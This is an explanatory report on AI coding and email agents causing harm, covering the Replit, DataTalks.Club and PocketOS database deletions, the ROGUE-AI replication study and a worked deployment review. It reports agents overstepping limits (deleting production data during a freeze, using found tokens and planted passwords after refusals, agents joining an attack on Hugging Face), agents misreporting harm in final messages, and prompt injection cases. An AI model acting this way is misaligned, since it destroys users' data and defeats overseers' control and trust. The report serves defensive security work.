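In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes without his permission. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent reportedly ran destructive commands anyway and deleted a live production database. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he was able to recover the data.

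Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted by NDTV, calling it "unacceptable" and saying it "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development databases from production databases. It also improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch live code.

The deletion may have happened because the agent disregarded an instruction, or because the setup let routine development work destroy live data. Replit's separation of the databases addresses the second explanation, and ROGUE-AI tests it.

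In the simulation, an agent works on a small application during a code freeze, and the user reports that a search for executives is broken. The tests use the same database as the live site, a fact recorded in a text file in the project. The test setup deletes and recreates the table of executives, so an agent that repairs the search and runs the tests to check its work wipes 1,206 production records. The control version has the same task, freeze and tools, but its tests use a temporary database.

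The effect of the shared database on a given model $M$ is

$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid \mathrm{do}(H)] - \Pr[h \mid \mathrm{do}(\neg H)],$$

where $h$ is the harm (lost records) and $H$ is the hazard (the shared database). The notation $\mathrm{do}(H)$ means that the experimenter puts the hazard in place. Comparing real companies that happen to share databases with companies that don't would be less reliable, because the first group may be careless in other ways too. If a model loses records in 6 of 12 runs with the shared database and in none of 12 control runs, the estimated effect is 0.5.

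This estimate is sound only if the hazard can lead to the harm, the harm cannot happen without the hazard, and the incident and control versions differ only in the hazard. Wang and colleagues check the first two conditions with a script written to act recklessly, which must destroy records in the incident version and fail to do so in the control. They check the third with software that compares the files, tools and prompts of the two versions.

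For the result to apply to the original incident, ordinary work on the task must also lead to the hazard, and each element of the simulation must come from a public source or be a neutral default. A simulation fails if its builder added a deadline, prohibition or hint that the sources don't mention.

The current models that Wang and colleagues tested wiped the records in about half of the runs, while the records survived in all 15 control runs. The rate varied widely by model. GPT-5.6-luna wiped the records in none of 60 further runs, GPT-5.6-sol in none of 3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 3, so most of the deletions must have come from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

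The result supports Replit's decision to separate the databases. It cannot show that Lemkin's agent took the same steps, because the researchers had no access to Replit's logs. The freeze alone gave little protection in either the incident or the simulation.

### How many incidents could be reproduced

Wang and colleagues compared each of 253 reported incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 with the most detailed source they could open. They corrected 76 records, usually a number, a date or the name of a model, and found two that their sources contradicted. One was based on a headline that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. This left 199 suitable incidents, and the team built 108 replications covering 96 of them.

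Across all the replications, the five models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs, depending on the model. In control runs, which removed one feature of the environment, the rate was at most 1 percent. The tasks were therefore almost never harmful without that feature.

The paper also reports that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89 percent of its replications. This measure is lenient, because a single harmful run counts as a reproduction. In the main experiment, the five current models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53 percent. Older or weaker models reproduced another 23. The remaining 16 successes required changes, such as giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail missing from the simulation. The 89 percent therefore means that most of the reports describe something that can happen with some model, including mistakes that the five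 current models no longer made.

Twelve replications, including versions of Amazon's Cost Explorer outage and the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, never produced the harm. The original reports could still be true. Reports of deletions usually give the harmful command but leave out the conversation that led to it, so whoever builds the replication has to guess. A model that caused no harm in 15 runs could also still have a true rate of harm as high as about 20 percent.

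Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. In tests on 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12 percent of runs, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the five other models.

Overall, the environment affected harm much more than the model did. Differences between the replications explained 75 percent of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2 percent. In 69 of the replications, either all five models caused harm or none did. But in the other 39, some models caused harm and others did not, as in the Replit case, so a company's choice of model can still determine whether a particular hazard leads to harm.

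### Why attacks dominate the catalog but not the reported harm

Most of the real-world harm that Wang and colleagues cataloged involved no attack on the agent. Across all 199 incidents, however, the most common root cause was untrusted instructions, the weakness behind prompt injection. The table, whose third row is calculated from the paper's totals, shows why both are true.

| Evidence for the incident | Incidents | Prompt injection | No attacker |
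|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in actual use | 72 | 2 | 62 |
| Attack that researchers demonstrated on a product | 89 | 76 | 1 |
| Vendor evaluations and threat reports | 38 | 4 | 27 |
| Total | 199 | 82 | 90 |

Researchers look for prompt injection because it is new and vendors take reports of it seriously, so demonstrations make up much of the catalog. People who lose data in actual use usually report more ordinary events. Data loss was the most common harm in the first row, occurring in 32 of the 72 incidents. The two most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a production database instead of a test copy, and taking a drastic step that would have needed someone's approval in a human process.

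In one such incident, a user asked an agent to reorganize documents kept in Apple's iCloud. To save space, the computer held only empty placeholders for some files. The agent copied the placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals. Wang and colleagues gave a simulation of this task to two commercial coding tools, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, and both lost the files in all three runs. In nine other simulations of destructive mistakes, neither tool did any harm.

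The true share of accidents may differ from 62 of 72 because successful thefts are probably underreported. A company notices within minutes that its database has gone, but an attack like EchoLeak leaves few traces. The share also depends on which incidents are counted. Among the registry's records in which a generative AI agent took the action and harm was realized, 44 were attacks and 34 had no adversary. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious and counted reports of attack campaigns separately, which may explain much of the difference. Accidents are a large part of the known harm in both collections.

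Evidence from the simulations doesn't depend on who reports which incidents. In replications of 12 prompt injection attacks on real products, the five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 runs, although the injected text often reached them. When an attacker supplied a tool that the user had chosen to install, the models caused harm in 49 to 73 percent of runs. An agent that resists instructions in a stranger's email may still follow a malicious plug-in's setup steps, because installing the plug-in is part of its task.

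### DataTalks.Club and PocketOS

Two deletions in 2026 resemble the one on Replit. In one, the programmer Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, was moving another of his websites to AWS. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post on his blog alexeyondata, describes how Claude Code ran a command that wiped the course platform's infrastructure. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent had advised him not to put both sites on the same infrastructure, but he thought separate setups weren't worth the trouble and cost.

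Grigorev used Terraform, a program that builds servers and databases from a written description. It keeps a state file listing what it has built and can therefore remove. According to Fortune (2026), an error in setting up a new laptop meant the automation could not distinguish the live system from things that were safe to remove. Claude Code was supposed to clean up duplicates, but it ran Terraform's "destroy" command against an outdated state file and erased the live site, including the database and its automatic backups. AWS support restored the data a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see.

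The other deletion happened in April at PocketOS, a software startup that was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, posting as lifeof_jer, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds with one request to Railway, the hosting company.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, summarize the steps before the deletion. The agent was working on a test environment when its credentials did not match. It searched for another way in and found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file. The backups were on the same storage volume as the database, so one deletion removed both. Railway recovered the data from its own backups and later changed its system to delay deletions.

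The token and the location of the backups explain the deletion better than the agent's written "confession", which the founder's post emphasizes. The confession listed the safety rules the agent had broken, but such text is poor evidence of what went wrong. In 77 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 136 harmful runs in ROGUE-AI, the final message omitted or denied the harm, and a fluent admission can be just as unreliable about causes.

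No known corporate mandate applied in any of the three cases. Lemkin was experimenting, Grigorev wanted to avoid maintaining two setups, and the PocketOS founder blames two vendors. The cases show that this kind of failure can happen without a usage target, but not whether targets make it more frequent. An employee under pressure from management might share infrastructure to save time, as Grigorev did, and nobody could tell from the deletion alone whether that pressure had contributed.

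### What limits the damage

In all three cases, the data was recovered through a system that the agent could not reach. Kaya and colleagues, whose team makes an open-source database tool, measured how much such protection helps when an agent can send commands directly to a database. They registered seven hypotheses before the main experiment, and three met the planned test.

The first tests used no AI and ran scripts of up to 21 typical mistakes on four common database systems. Without preparation, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and system permanently destroyed protected records. With the minimum backup that each system's maker recommends, none did. No legitimate changes happened between the backup and the mistake, so this result mainly confirms that the recommended instructions work. A company restoring yesterday's copy could still lose today's orders if it had not kept a log of changes.

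Six small language models then worked on tasks such as freeing disk space or clearing out test data on nine database systems, in 9,468 trials. On the standard settings, the four main models permanently destroyed protected rows in 0 to 15 percent of trials, depending on the system. Apache Cassandra had no permanent losses in 432 trials because it takes a snapshot before it empties or removes a table. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the model had destroyed only a backup copy stored beside the original. That is less serious than losing the original, but PocketOS lost the backups it would have needed in the same way.

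Restricting the agent's permissions helped only when the restriction covered the command that did the damage. The table gives the number of trials, out of 432, in which a model destroyed original records and not just the backup copy.

| Database system | Standard settings | Restricted permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 48 | 0 |
| Kafka | 14 | 0 |
| MySQL | 31 | 29 |
| PostgreSQL | 21 | 21 |

On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and the restricted account could not run them. On MySQL and PostgreSQL, the recommended restrictions stop an account from removing a table but still let it delete every row. Some agents deleted every row after the system refused their first command. Many other losses occurred because Kaya and colleagues had planted a prompt injection in a customer support note, instructing AI assistants to delete all cancelled orders.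 An account with permission to delete orders can carry out that instruction.

The experiment also included a planted administrator password. In the main trials with restricted permissions, agents saw the password 106 times and used it 24 times, usually after the system had refused a change. This pattern, which also occurred at PocketOS, suggests that a company should treat any credential an agent can read as one it may use, whatever permissions the agent's own account has.

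The models in this study were small enough to run on a laptop, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often commercial agents make mistakes. The database mechanisms are more general because a backup in a separate account works the same way whichever model made the mistake.

### Which defenses lowered harm

Wang and colleagues tested defenses that came from the incident reports or from vendors' repairs. They also built adaptive variants for many of these defenses, each presenting the same danger in a form that gets around the defense. The table combines the results for all five models.

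| Defense | Harmful runs | Harmful runs, adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| A user confirms each action | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of allowed actions and spending caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |

The rows cover different incidents, so small differences between them mean little, but the rise in the last column for tool checks is large. Those checks often matched the form of an action, such as a particular path on a website. When the same data appeared at a path the check did not cover, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three runs.

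Data-flow tracking follows information from where the agent read it to where the agent tries to send it. If the purchasing manager's assistant read a price in her private contract folder, the software would record the source and block the assistant from sending the price to a stranger, however the email was worded. This method suits data leakage well, but it would not prevent an accident like the one on Replit, since a deletion sends no data.

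Asking users to confirm actions can guard against both leaks and deletions, though real users will be less careful than the simulated one. It can also interfere with completing tasks. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation and 94 of 234 (40%) without any defense, although the other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without. A company could limit the burden by asking for confirmation only before deletions, payments and messages to outsiders.

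Checking tool descriptions for changes worked well against tools that change after a user has approved them. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when the software remembered only an approved tool's name, but in none of 16 when it also compared a digital fingerprint of the tool's description at every use.

The researchers propose placing a warning that states both the hazard and its consequence after each tool output. They tested it on replications where each model had usually caused harm. Without a warning, the models caused harm in 85 to 98 percent of runs. The warning nearly eliminated harm for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but other models still caused harm in up to 62 percent of runs. Repeating the relevant rule in the user's message was less effective, with harm in 67 to 80 percent of runs.

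The transcripts help explain this. In 64 of 164 harmful runs by two models, the agent had read output that revealed the hazard but did not identify the danger in its own text before acting. A freeze prohibits certain actions, and a warning that the tests will erase the production database shows that running them is one of those actions.

Somebody must know about a hazard before they can warn the model about it. An engineer who knows that the tests erase live data should give them a separate database. A warning is useful while that work is unfinished, or when the company does not control the system that needs changing. It also works only if the model acts on it, and in 22 of 49 harmful runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 15 of 49 by Gemini 3.5 Flash, even a warning immediately before the harmful step did not help.

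### The missing evidence on mandates

No public report from July to early December 2026 appears to document an adoption mandate causing a security failure at a company. The best-documented incident of those months arose instead from tests that OpenAI ran in July on the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of agents. The test environments were supposed to be isolated. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat and began to cooperate through a message board that one of them had opened. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached internal datasets and credentials.

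The agents were taking a test, so a target for employees' AI use would not explain what they did. ROGUE-AI could reproduce only the beginning of the incident. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of 35 agents that lacked a key for their task asked for it there. None of 70 agents posted when the same line listed a read-only page instead.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a smaller case that is closer to everyday office use. When a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, it collected all the settings stored on the computer and exposed live passwords. There is no reported link to a usage target here either.

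The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that mandates are harmless, because neither the registry nor ROGUE-AI's catalog has a category for management pressure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 incidents and found that reports rarely give consistent information even on approval requirements or the range of actions open to an agent. A journalist can learn about those from a product's settings, but it is much harder to discover from outside whether a manager skipped a check to meet a target.

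In the simulations, removing wording that put pressure on the agent reduced harm more for the two GPT models than for the others, to 16 percent of runs for GPT-5.6-sol. An employee with a deadline may well write more urgent instructions, which would be a fifth way for a mandate to cause a security failure. Nobody has tested whether employees with usage targets write more urgent prompts. A company that keeps its employees' prompts, as the Chinese medical-device company did, could compare those written just before a deadline with the rest.

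## How a deployment review works and what it can catch

Suppose a company that makes industrial pumps wants an AI agent to help its 60 salespeople with email. The agent would read each of the roughly 600 messages that arrive from outside each day, look up orders and prices in the customer database, and send a reply. It would combine all three elements of the lethal trifecta. It could also do harm without an attacker, for example by quoting one customer's discount to another. A deployment review must decide whether the agent may go live, and with what access.

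Official guidance helps with parts of this. OWASP (2025) worked with more than 100 experts to list the ten most critical risks for agents. The first four are malicious content that redirects an agent, misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of inherited credentials and compromised components from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) revised its older list for LLM applications after testing experts' judgment against thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection stayed first and that excessive agency, which includes excessive permissions, now ranks third.

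Government advice is still incomplete. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but the only draft outline on NIST's page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* covers predictive AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on August 20, 2026, that formal guidance will eventually replace.

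The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the strictest advice, telling organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider simpler solutions first. Customer records are sensitive, so a reviewer who took this advice literally would reject the agent here. The reviewer should at least ask whether an order-tracking page would be enough. In this example, the head of sales answers that customers already have one and send emails anyway.

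Four people share the decisions. The head of sales owns the agent, and the database manager decides who may read customer records. A security reviewer can block the agent's release. The finance director, who has no sales target to meet, accepts any remaining risk in writing.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence required | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map data flows | Security reviewer | A diagram that matches the network traffic of a test run | A destination nobody can explain |
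| List permissions and tokens | Database manager | Attempts to read and change records from the agent's own account | Access that no feature uses, or a token without an owner |
| Remove one trifecta element | Head of sales chooses, reviewer confirms | Failed attempts to use the missing element | All three elements without supervision |
| Run conventional and injection tests | Security reviewer | Results with the number and variety of trials | Private data reaching an outsider |
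| Set approvals | Database manager and head of sales | A test action that stops until somebody approves it | An irreversible action the agent can complete alone |
| Release in stages | Head of sales and reviewer | Results of the previous stage against limits set beforehand | A missed limit or an unexplained error |
| Log | Security reviewer | An outsider to the project reconstructs one message | Logs the agent can edit |
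| Rehearse shutdown | Manager on duty | A timed drill | Any access that survives the drill |

### Following the data

The developers draw a diagram of every source of text and every place the text can go. It shows emails coming from outside the company and customer records coming from inside. When the reviewer opens a few records, she finds that salespeople have pasted whole customer emails into the notes field. The database therefore also contains text from outside, and a prompt injection that arrived in March could remain there until the agent opened the record in June.

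The routes by which data can leave the system are harder to see. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* points out that data can leak from a model's input, stored documents, logs, memories and tool outputs, and that each needs its own protection. For example, limiting which records the agent retrieves does not protect a password that a developer wrote into the system prompt.

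The reviewer runs the agent for a day on invented customers and compares its network traffic with the diagram. She finds that an outside crash-reporting service, missing from the diagram, receives the full prompt whenever the agent fails. The developers had left it out because it came with a standard software package. They remove the prompts from the crash reports. They also follow the NCSC's advice to deny network connections by default and allow only listed ones, so that any connection they have overlooked will be blocked.

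### Narrowing permissions and tokens

The developers asked for an account that could read and edit all 40,000 customer records, because they could not predict which customers would email. The database manager asks them to name the feature that uses each permission. Answering an email requires the sender's orders and prices, but no feature uses bank details or edits a record.

The developers replace the general search with a narrow lookup. Ordinary software takes the sender's address from the email, checks that the sender did not forge it, and returns only that customer's orders and prices. The model cannot supply a different address. This design drops the model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is reading, following a rule that David C quotes from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A customer who plants an injection can reach only their own order history,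 which they could already get by phone.

The lookup has to leave out internal notes that the customer is not supposed to see, such as "would accept a 10 percent increase". It won't stop a thief who has taken over a customer's real mailbox, though the thief would get one customer's orders instead of 40,000.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the general reason for this kind of check. A valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorized, so the company has to verify at every request on whose behalf the agent is acting. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a support agent relies on permission decisions stored at startup. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can then use account functions that should have required a fresh check.

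The agent also gets its own identity and short-lived credentials, as the NCSC recommends, so that nobody can mistake its actions for a salesperson's. The reviewer applies the checks that would have helped Drift's customers, such as limits on what each token can access and where it can be used.

### Removing one element of the trifecta

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a design rule. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injections reliably, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

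- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties requires supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third element because it includes changing things, so the rule also covers an injection that deletes records without stealing them.

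The head of sales has to decide what to give up. If the agent reads email only from trusted senders, it cannot answer new customers. Without the customer database, it can describe pumps but cannot say when an order will arrive. If only a salesperson can send its replies, the agent stays mostly useful but takes up some of the salesperson's time.

She splits the work between two agents instead. About 350 of the 600 daily emails ask general questions, which a catalog agent with no access to customer records answers automatically. A records agent uses the narrow lookup to draft replies to the other 250, and salespeople send them. Each salesperson then checks about four drafts a day instead of ten messages. If the sorting software sends an email to the wrong agent, no private data escapes, because the catalog agent has none. The catalog agent may pass an email to the records agent, but the records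 agent may not pass anything back, because the catalog agent could send it out.

To confirm the split, the reviewer asks the catalog agent for a customer's order and tells the records agent to send a message. Both attempts should fail because the agents' accounts lack permission, regardless of what the models output.

Meta warns that the rule does not protect against agents' own mistakes or excessive permissions. The exposure that followed a Meta agent's forum post five months later involved no attacker, so the rule would not have prevented it. Even when the records agent satisfies the rule, it can misread an order and draft the wrong delivery date.

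### Designs that limit what injected text can do

The head of sales would still prefer the records agent to send its own replies. Some designs make this safer by setting the agent's steps before it reads any untrusted text. David C recommends early work on this, the CaMeL design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google and ETH Zurich.

CaMeL uses two models and a separate program. The first model receives only the trusted request, such as "answer this customer's question about an order", and writes the steps as code: open the email, extract the order number, look up the order, write a reply, and send it to the sender. The second model reads the email and extracts the order number, but has no tools. The program runs the code, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the company's rules before every tool call.

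Suppose the email tells the agent to send the price list to another address. The second model may follow that instruction and return nonsense instead of an order number, but it cannot add a step to the code. It could also return another customer's order number, which would pass through the remaining steps normally because the order is real. A rule that an order may go only to the customer who placed it stops this, because the program can check whose order it is and who will receive the reply.

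This protection reduces the number of tasks a system can complete. On AgentDojo, a test set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. The models dated from 2025, so both figures might be higher today. Tracking data in this way also did well in ROGUE-AI's simulations.

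The guarantee covers actions but mostly not wording, so a hostile email can still produce a misleading reply to its own sender. Someone also has to write and update the rules. The design suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. It works poorly for requests like "do whatever this email asks", because the steps depend on the untrusted text.

A simpler design lets the model choose only from a fixed set of replies. The company could write 20 of them ("your order left our warehouse on...") and have ordinary software fill in the date. An injection might trigger the wrong reply, but it could not make the agent promise a discount. The pump company uses this design for delivery questions and still has salespeople approve everything else.

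### Testing the tools and then the model

David C describes the worst case of a prompt injection as giving an attacker direct access to the agent's tools. The reviewer can test that case without writing an injection by sending requests to the tools herself, as if an attacker fully controlled the model. She tries to read another customer's prices, delete a record and email a stranger. If the tools reject these requests, no wording in an email can make them succeed through the model. She also runs the conventional tests that Lilli needed, including requests without a login and requests with altered field names.

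Injection tests check for harm that the agent's tools make possible. The catalog agent has to be able to write to strangers, and a hostile email might get it to promise a 60 percent discount in the company's name. The tester writes 300 different emails that attempt this, and none succeeds. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) found that input filters and other defenses that relied on a model to protect itself failed against an attacker who kept adapting. There were no leaks when a fixed check blocked any reply containing the protected text.

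### What a clean test proves

Even for a fixed set of attacks, no successes in 300 trials does not mean a success rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$, the share of successes in $n$ trials varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every value of $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed share, which gives 95 percent confidence. When the observed share is zero, the highest such value satisfies

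$$p = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides and solving for $p$ gives

$$p_{\max} = \frac{3.84}{n + 3.84}.$$

The upper bound is about 20 percent for 15 trials and 1.3 percent for 300. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper bound is 2.9 percent.

If the catalog agent then receives 1,000 hostile emails, about 13 would succeed at a rate of 1.3 percent. The true number may be zero, but 300 clean trials cannot rule out 13. The tester would need about 3,800 clean trials to lower the bound to one success per 1,000 emails.

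The bound holds only if the trials are independent and the hostile emails the agent receives in use resemble those in the test. It fails if the tester sent the same email 300 times, since a different email might succeed on the first try. It also fails if the developers fixed the agent until it passed and then reported the result on the same emails, so the tester should keep a fresh set for the final run. Updating the model can also invalidate the bound.

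The most serious problem is that attackers choose their emails. Once an attacker finds wording that works, they will send it again, so the next 1,000 emails may succeed far more often than 1.3 percent of the time. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that current evaluations can be sensitive to minor changes in meaning and only partly capture real conditions. Clean results are a reason to continue with the release, but the limits on the tools matter more because they don't require the reviewers to guess the attacker's wording.

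The finance director has to accept the remaining risk. In this case, she decides that a false discount from the catalog agent would be embarrassing but bearable, because every reply states that only a signed quote is binding. David C writes that a task may not be a good use of a language model if the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Approvals that people actually read

The Australian guidance recommends sorting an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. For example, the records agent may save a draft without approval because that is easy to undo, but a salesperson has to approve an email before it is sent because sending cannot be undone.

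DIGIT reports that the NCSC distinguishes three levels of human involvement: people can approve actions in advance, watch and intervene, or leave the system to run without review. The pump company requires advance approval for replies based on customer records. For catalog replies, a salesperson watches a live list and can pause the agent.

An approval step is weaker if people click "approve" without reading, and Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Direct measurements of how often office workers do this with AI agents are hard to find, but related work gives reason for concern. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centers, where analysts already sort through many false alarms. As they hand more work to language models, these practitioners worry less about false alarms and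 more about threats that people miss because they rely on the model. The interviews record opinions, not error rates, but the interviewees check alerts for a living.

The company can reduce the problem by asking for fewer approvals and by stating the consequence in each request. "This reply offers Harbor Foods a 30 percent discount; its contract specifies 12 percent" gives a salesperson more reason to stop than "Approve message 4417?" Ordinary software should produce that comparison from the database, because a hijacked model could write a falsely reassuring one.

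The company can also measure how carefully salespeople check drafts before approving them. Each month it plants 40 faulty drafts among the real ones, and software stops these from being sent even if someone approves them. If salespeople approve six, they miss 15 percent. At that rate, if 13 hostile emails produced bad drafts, about two would be sent, assuming that an attacker's drafts are no more convincing than the planted ones. Salespeople may resent being tested, so the company should use the results to improve the approval screen, not to rank people.

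### Release, logs and shutdown

The Australian guidance recommends releasing an agent in phases, with more access and autonomy as evidence accumulates. For the first two weeks, five salespeople use the records agent and check about 200 drafts, none of which contains another customer's data. By the formula above, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1.9 percent. All 60 salespeople then use the agent for another two weeks, and 2,500 drafts without such an error lower this upper limit to 0.15 percent. These drafts answer ordinary emails, so the figures apply to accidental errors and don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

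The reviewer and the head of sales set the limits for each stage before it begins. Otherwise, a manager who has already announced the launch will be tempted to accept a bad result. Later changes get extra checks only where an error could spread widely. Amazon's "controlled friction" for its most important systems was based on the same idea.

Logs should let someone outside the project reconstruct why the agent wrote a particular message. They record the incoming email, the customer records the agent read, its tool calls and the name of the approver. They should also include refused tool calls because, as David C notes, attackers usually have to refine an attack, and their failed attempts may give early warning. For example, if one customer's email triggers nine refused lookups in an hour, someone should follow up by phone.

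The agent must not be able to alter these logs. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The company's logs also contain customers' data, so the company restricts who can read them and deletes old ones on a schedule.

The NCSC advises organizations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. When the pump company rehearses this, the manager on duty stops new sessions, revokes the agent's tokens and blocks its network access. In the first drill, 14 replies still go out because the catalog agent has already passed them to the mail server. The developers add a command that empties the mail queue, and the company repeats the drill.

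The drill also shows whether salespeople can still answer a delivery question without the agent. The manager on duty needs permission to stop the agent without first reaching the head of sales. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, an agent is not ready for deployment if the organization cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

### When the vendor changes the product

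A review before launch cannot fully account for later changes, and the vendor may change the product the next week. Vendors usually update hosted products without asking the customer, but a company that runs the software itself can approve a particular version and block others, as the Australian guidance recommends for agents' tools.

For hosted products, the company reruns the automated tests every night. The tests send the forbidden tool requests, plant an invented customer's data and check that the approval step still works. If a test fails, software stops the catalog agent and limits the records agent to draft mode until someone reviews the failure. Copilot Chat ignored confidentiality labels for weeks, and nightly testing can shorten an exposure like that to about a day. The tests catch only the problems they cover, and a customer still cannot inspect the vendor's code. The contract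 should require notice of new features, which should be off by default.

The company's own changes can also require repeating part of the review. In September, the head of sales asks to let the records agent issue refunds. That adds an irreversible action and a connection to the payment system, so the reviewer repeats only the steps on permissions, the trifecta, testing and approvals. She doesn't need to repeat any steps when someone corrects a spelling mistake in a standard reply.

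### The cost of waiting

Suppose the review takes three weeks, and the records agent would save six minutes on each of its 250 daily emails. Salespeople would lose 375 hours to the delay, and competitors may not be waiting. The security staff whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed were strongly willing to adopt language models despite their concerns, and said competitive pressure left few alternatives.

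The company can reduce the work of reviewing deployments by matching each review to the risk. The catalog agent has no private data, so it needs only a short review and can start in the first week. Most of the practitioners in those interviews similarly valued the models for repetitive work, such as reports, but rejected them for core security decisions.

Usage figures can also exaggerate how much a company loses from a delay. At the Chinese medical-device company, much of the use under the higher quota was padding, and the company would have lost almost nothing by postponing it. The study did not examine delays caused by security reviews, and nobody seems to have measured the losses from those delays across companies.

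A slow review can make security worse if employees turn to unapproved tools. A salesperson with 20 unanswered emails may paste them into a personal chatbot account. During the review, the company should offer an approved assistant that isn't connected to other systems and tell staff what they may enter. It should also promise a decision within a set time, such as five working days for a tool without private data, and give a reason if it refuses.

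Rushing the approval would not remove this danger, because approved tools can leak data too. If reviewers approve a tool with excessive permissions to keep employees from using worse ones, they may move the leak to a system that holds more data.

### Writing a mandate that review can survive

The pump company's chief executive had planned to announce that 80 percent of salespeople must use the agent every week by June 30. Each week of review would leave the head of sales less time to meet that target, and salespeople could meet it by making pointless requests. A better target is for customers to receive a correct answer within four hours, down from a day, with salespeople free to use any approved tool or none.

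People can game outcome targets too. A target that measures only speed would encourage the same shortcuts as a usage target, because a salesperson could meet it by answering quickly and badly. Somebody outside sales therefore checks a random sample of 50 replies a month for accuracy. The target should also count improper disclosures and emergency stops, without punishing employees who report them.

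The mandate has to protect the reviewer's power to stop a launch. She should report to someone without a sales target, and her performance evaluation should not depend on how many launches she approves. Time spent in review should not count toward the team's deadline, provided the team has supplied the evidence she asked for. She should also have a deadline, because teams will bypass the review if she can delay them indefinitely.

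The chief executive may still overrule her. The mandate can require a written decision that states which check is missing, why it was skipped, who accepts the risk and when the team will complete it. Until then, the agent runs with reduced access.

Access should expire too. The company reviews the agent every six months, and earlier if it gains a data source, an action or a new group of users. The NCSC similarly advises organizations to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate to the risk they will tolerate. Without an expiry date, small additions can add up to more access than anyone would have approved at once.

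Nobody has tested whether companies with mandates like this have fewer security failures. The Hong Kong study supports only one part of the argument, that a lower usage target reduces padding. The written overrides would help answer the larger question because they would record when a manager skipped a check and whether a target was the reason.
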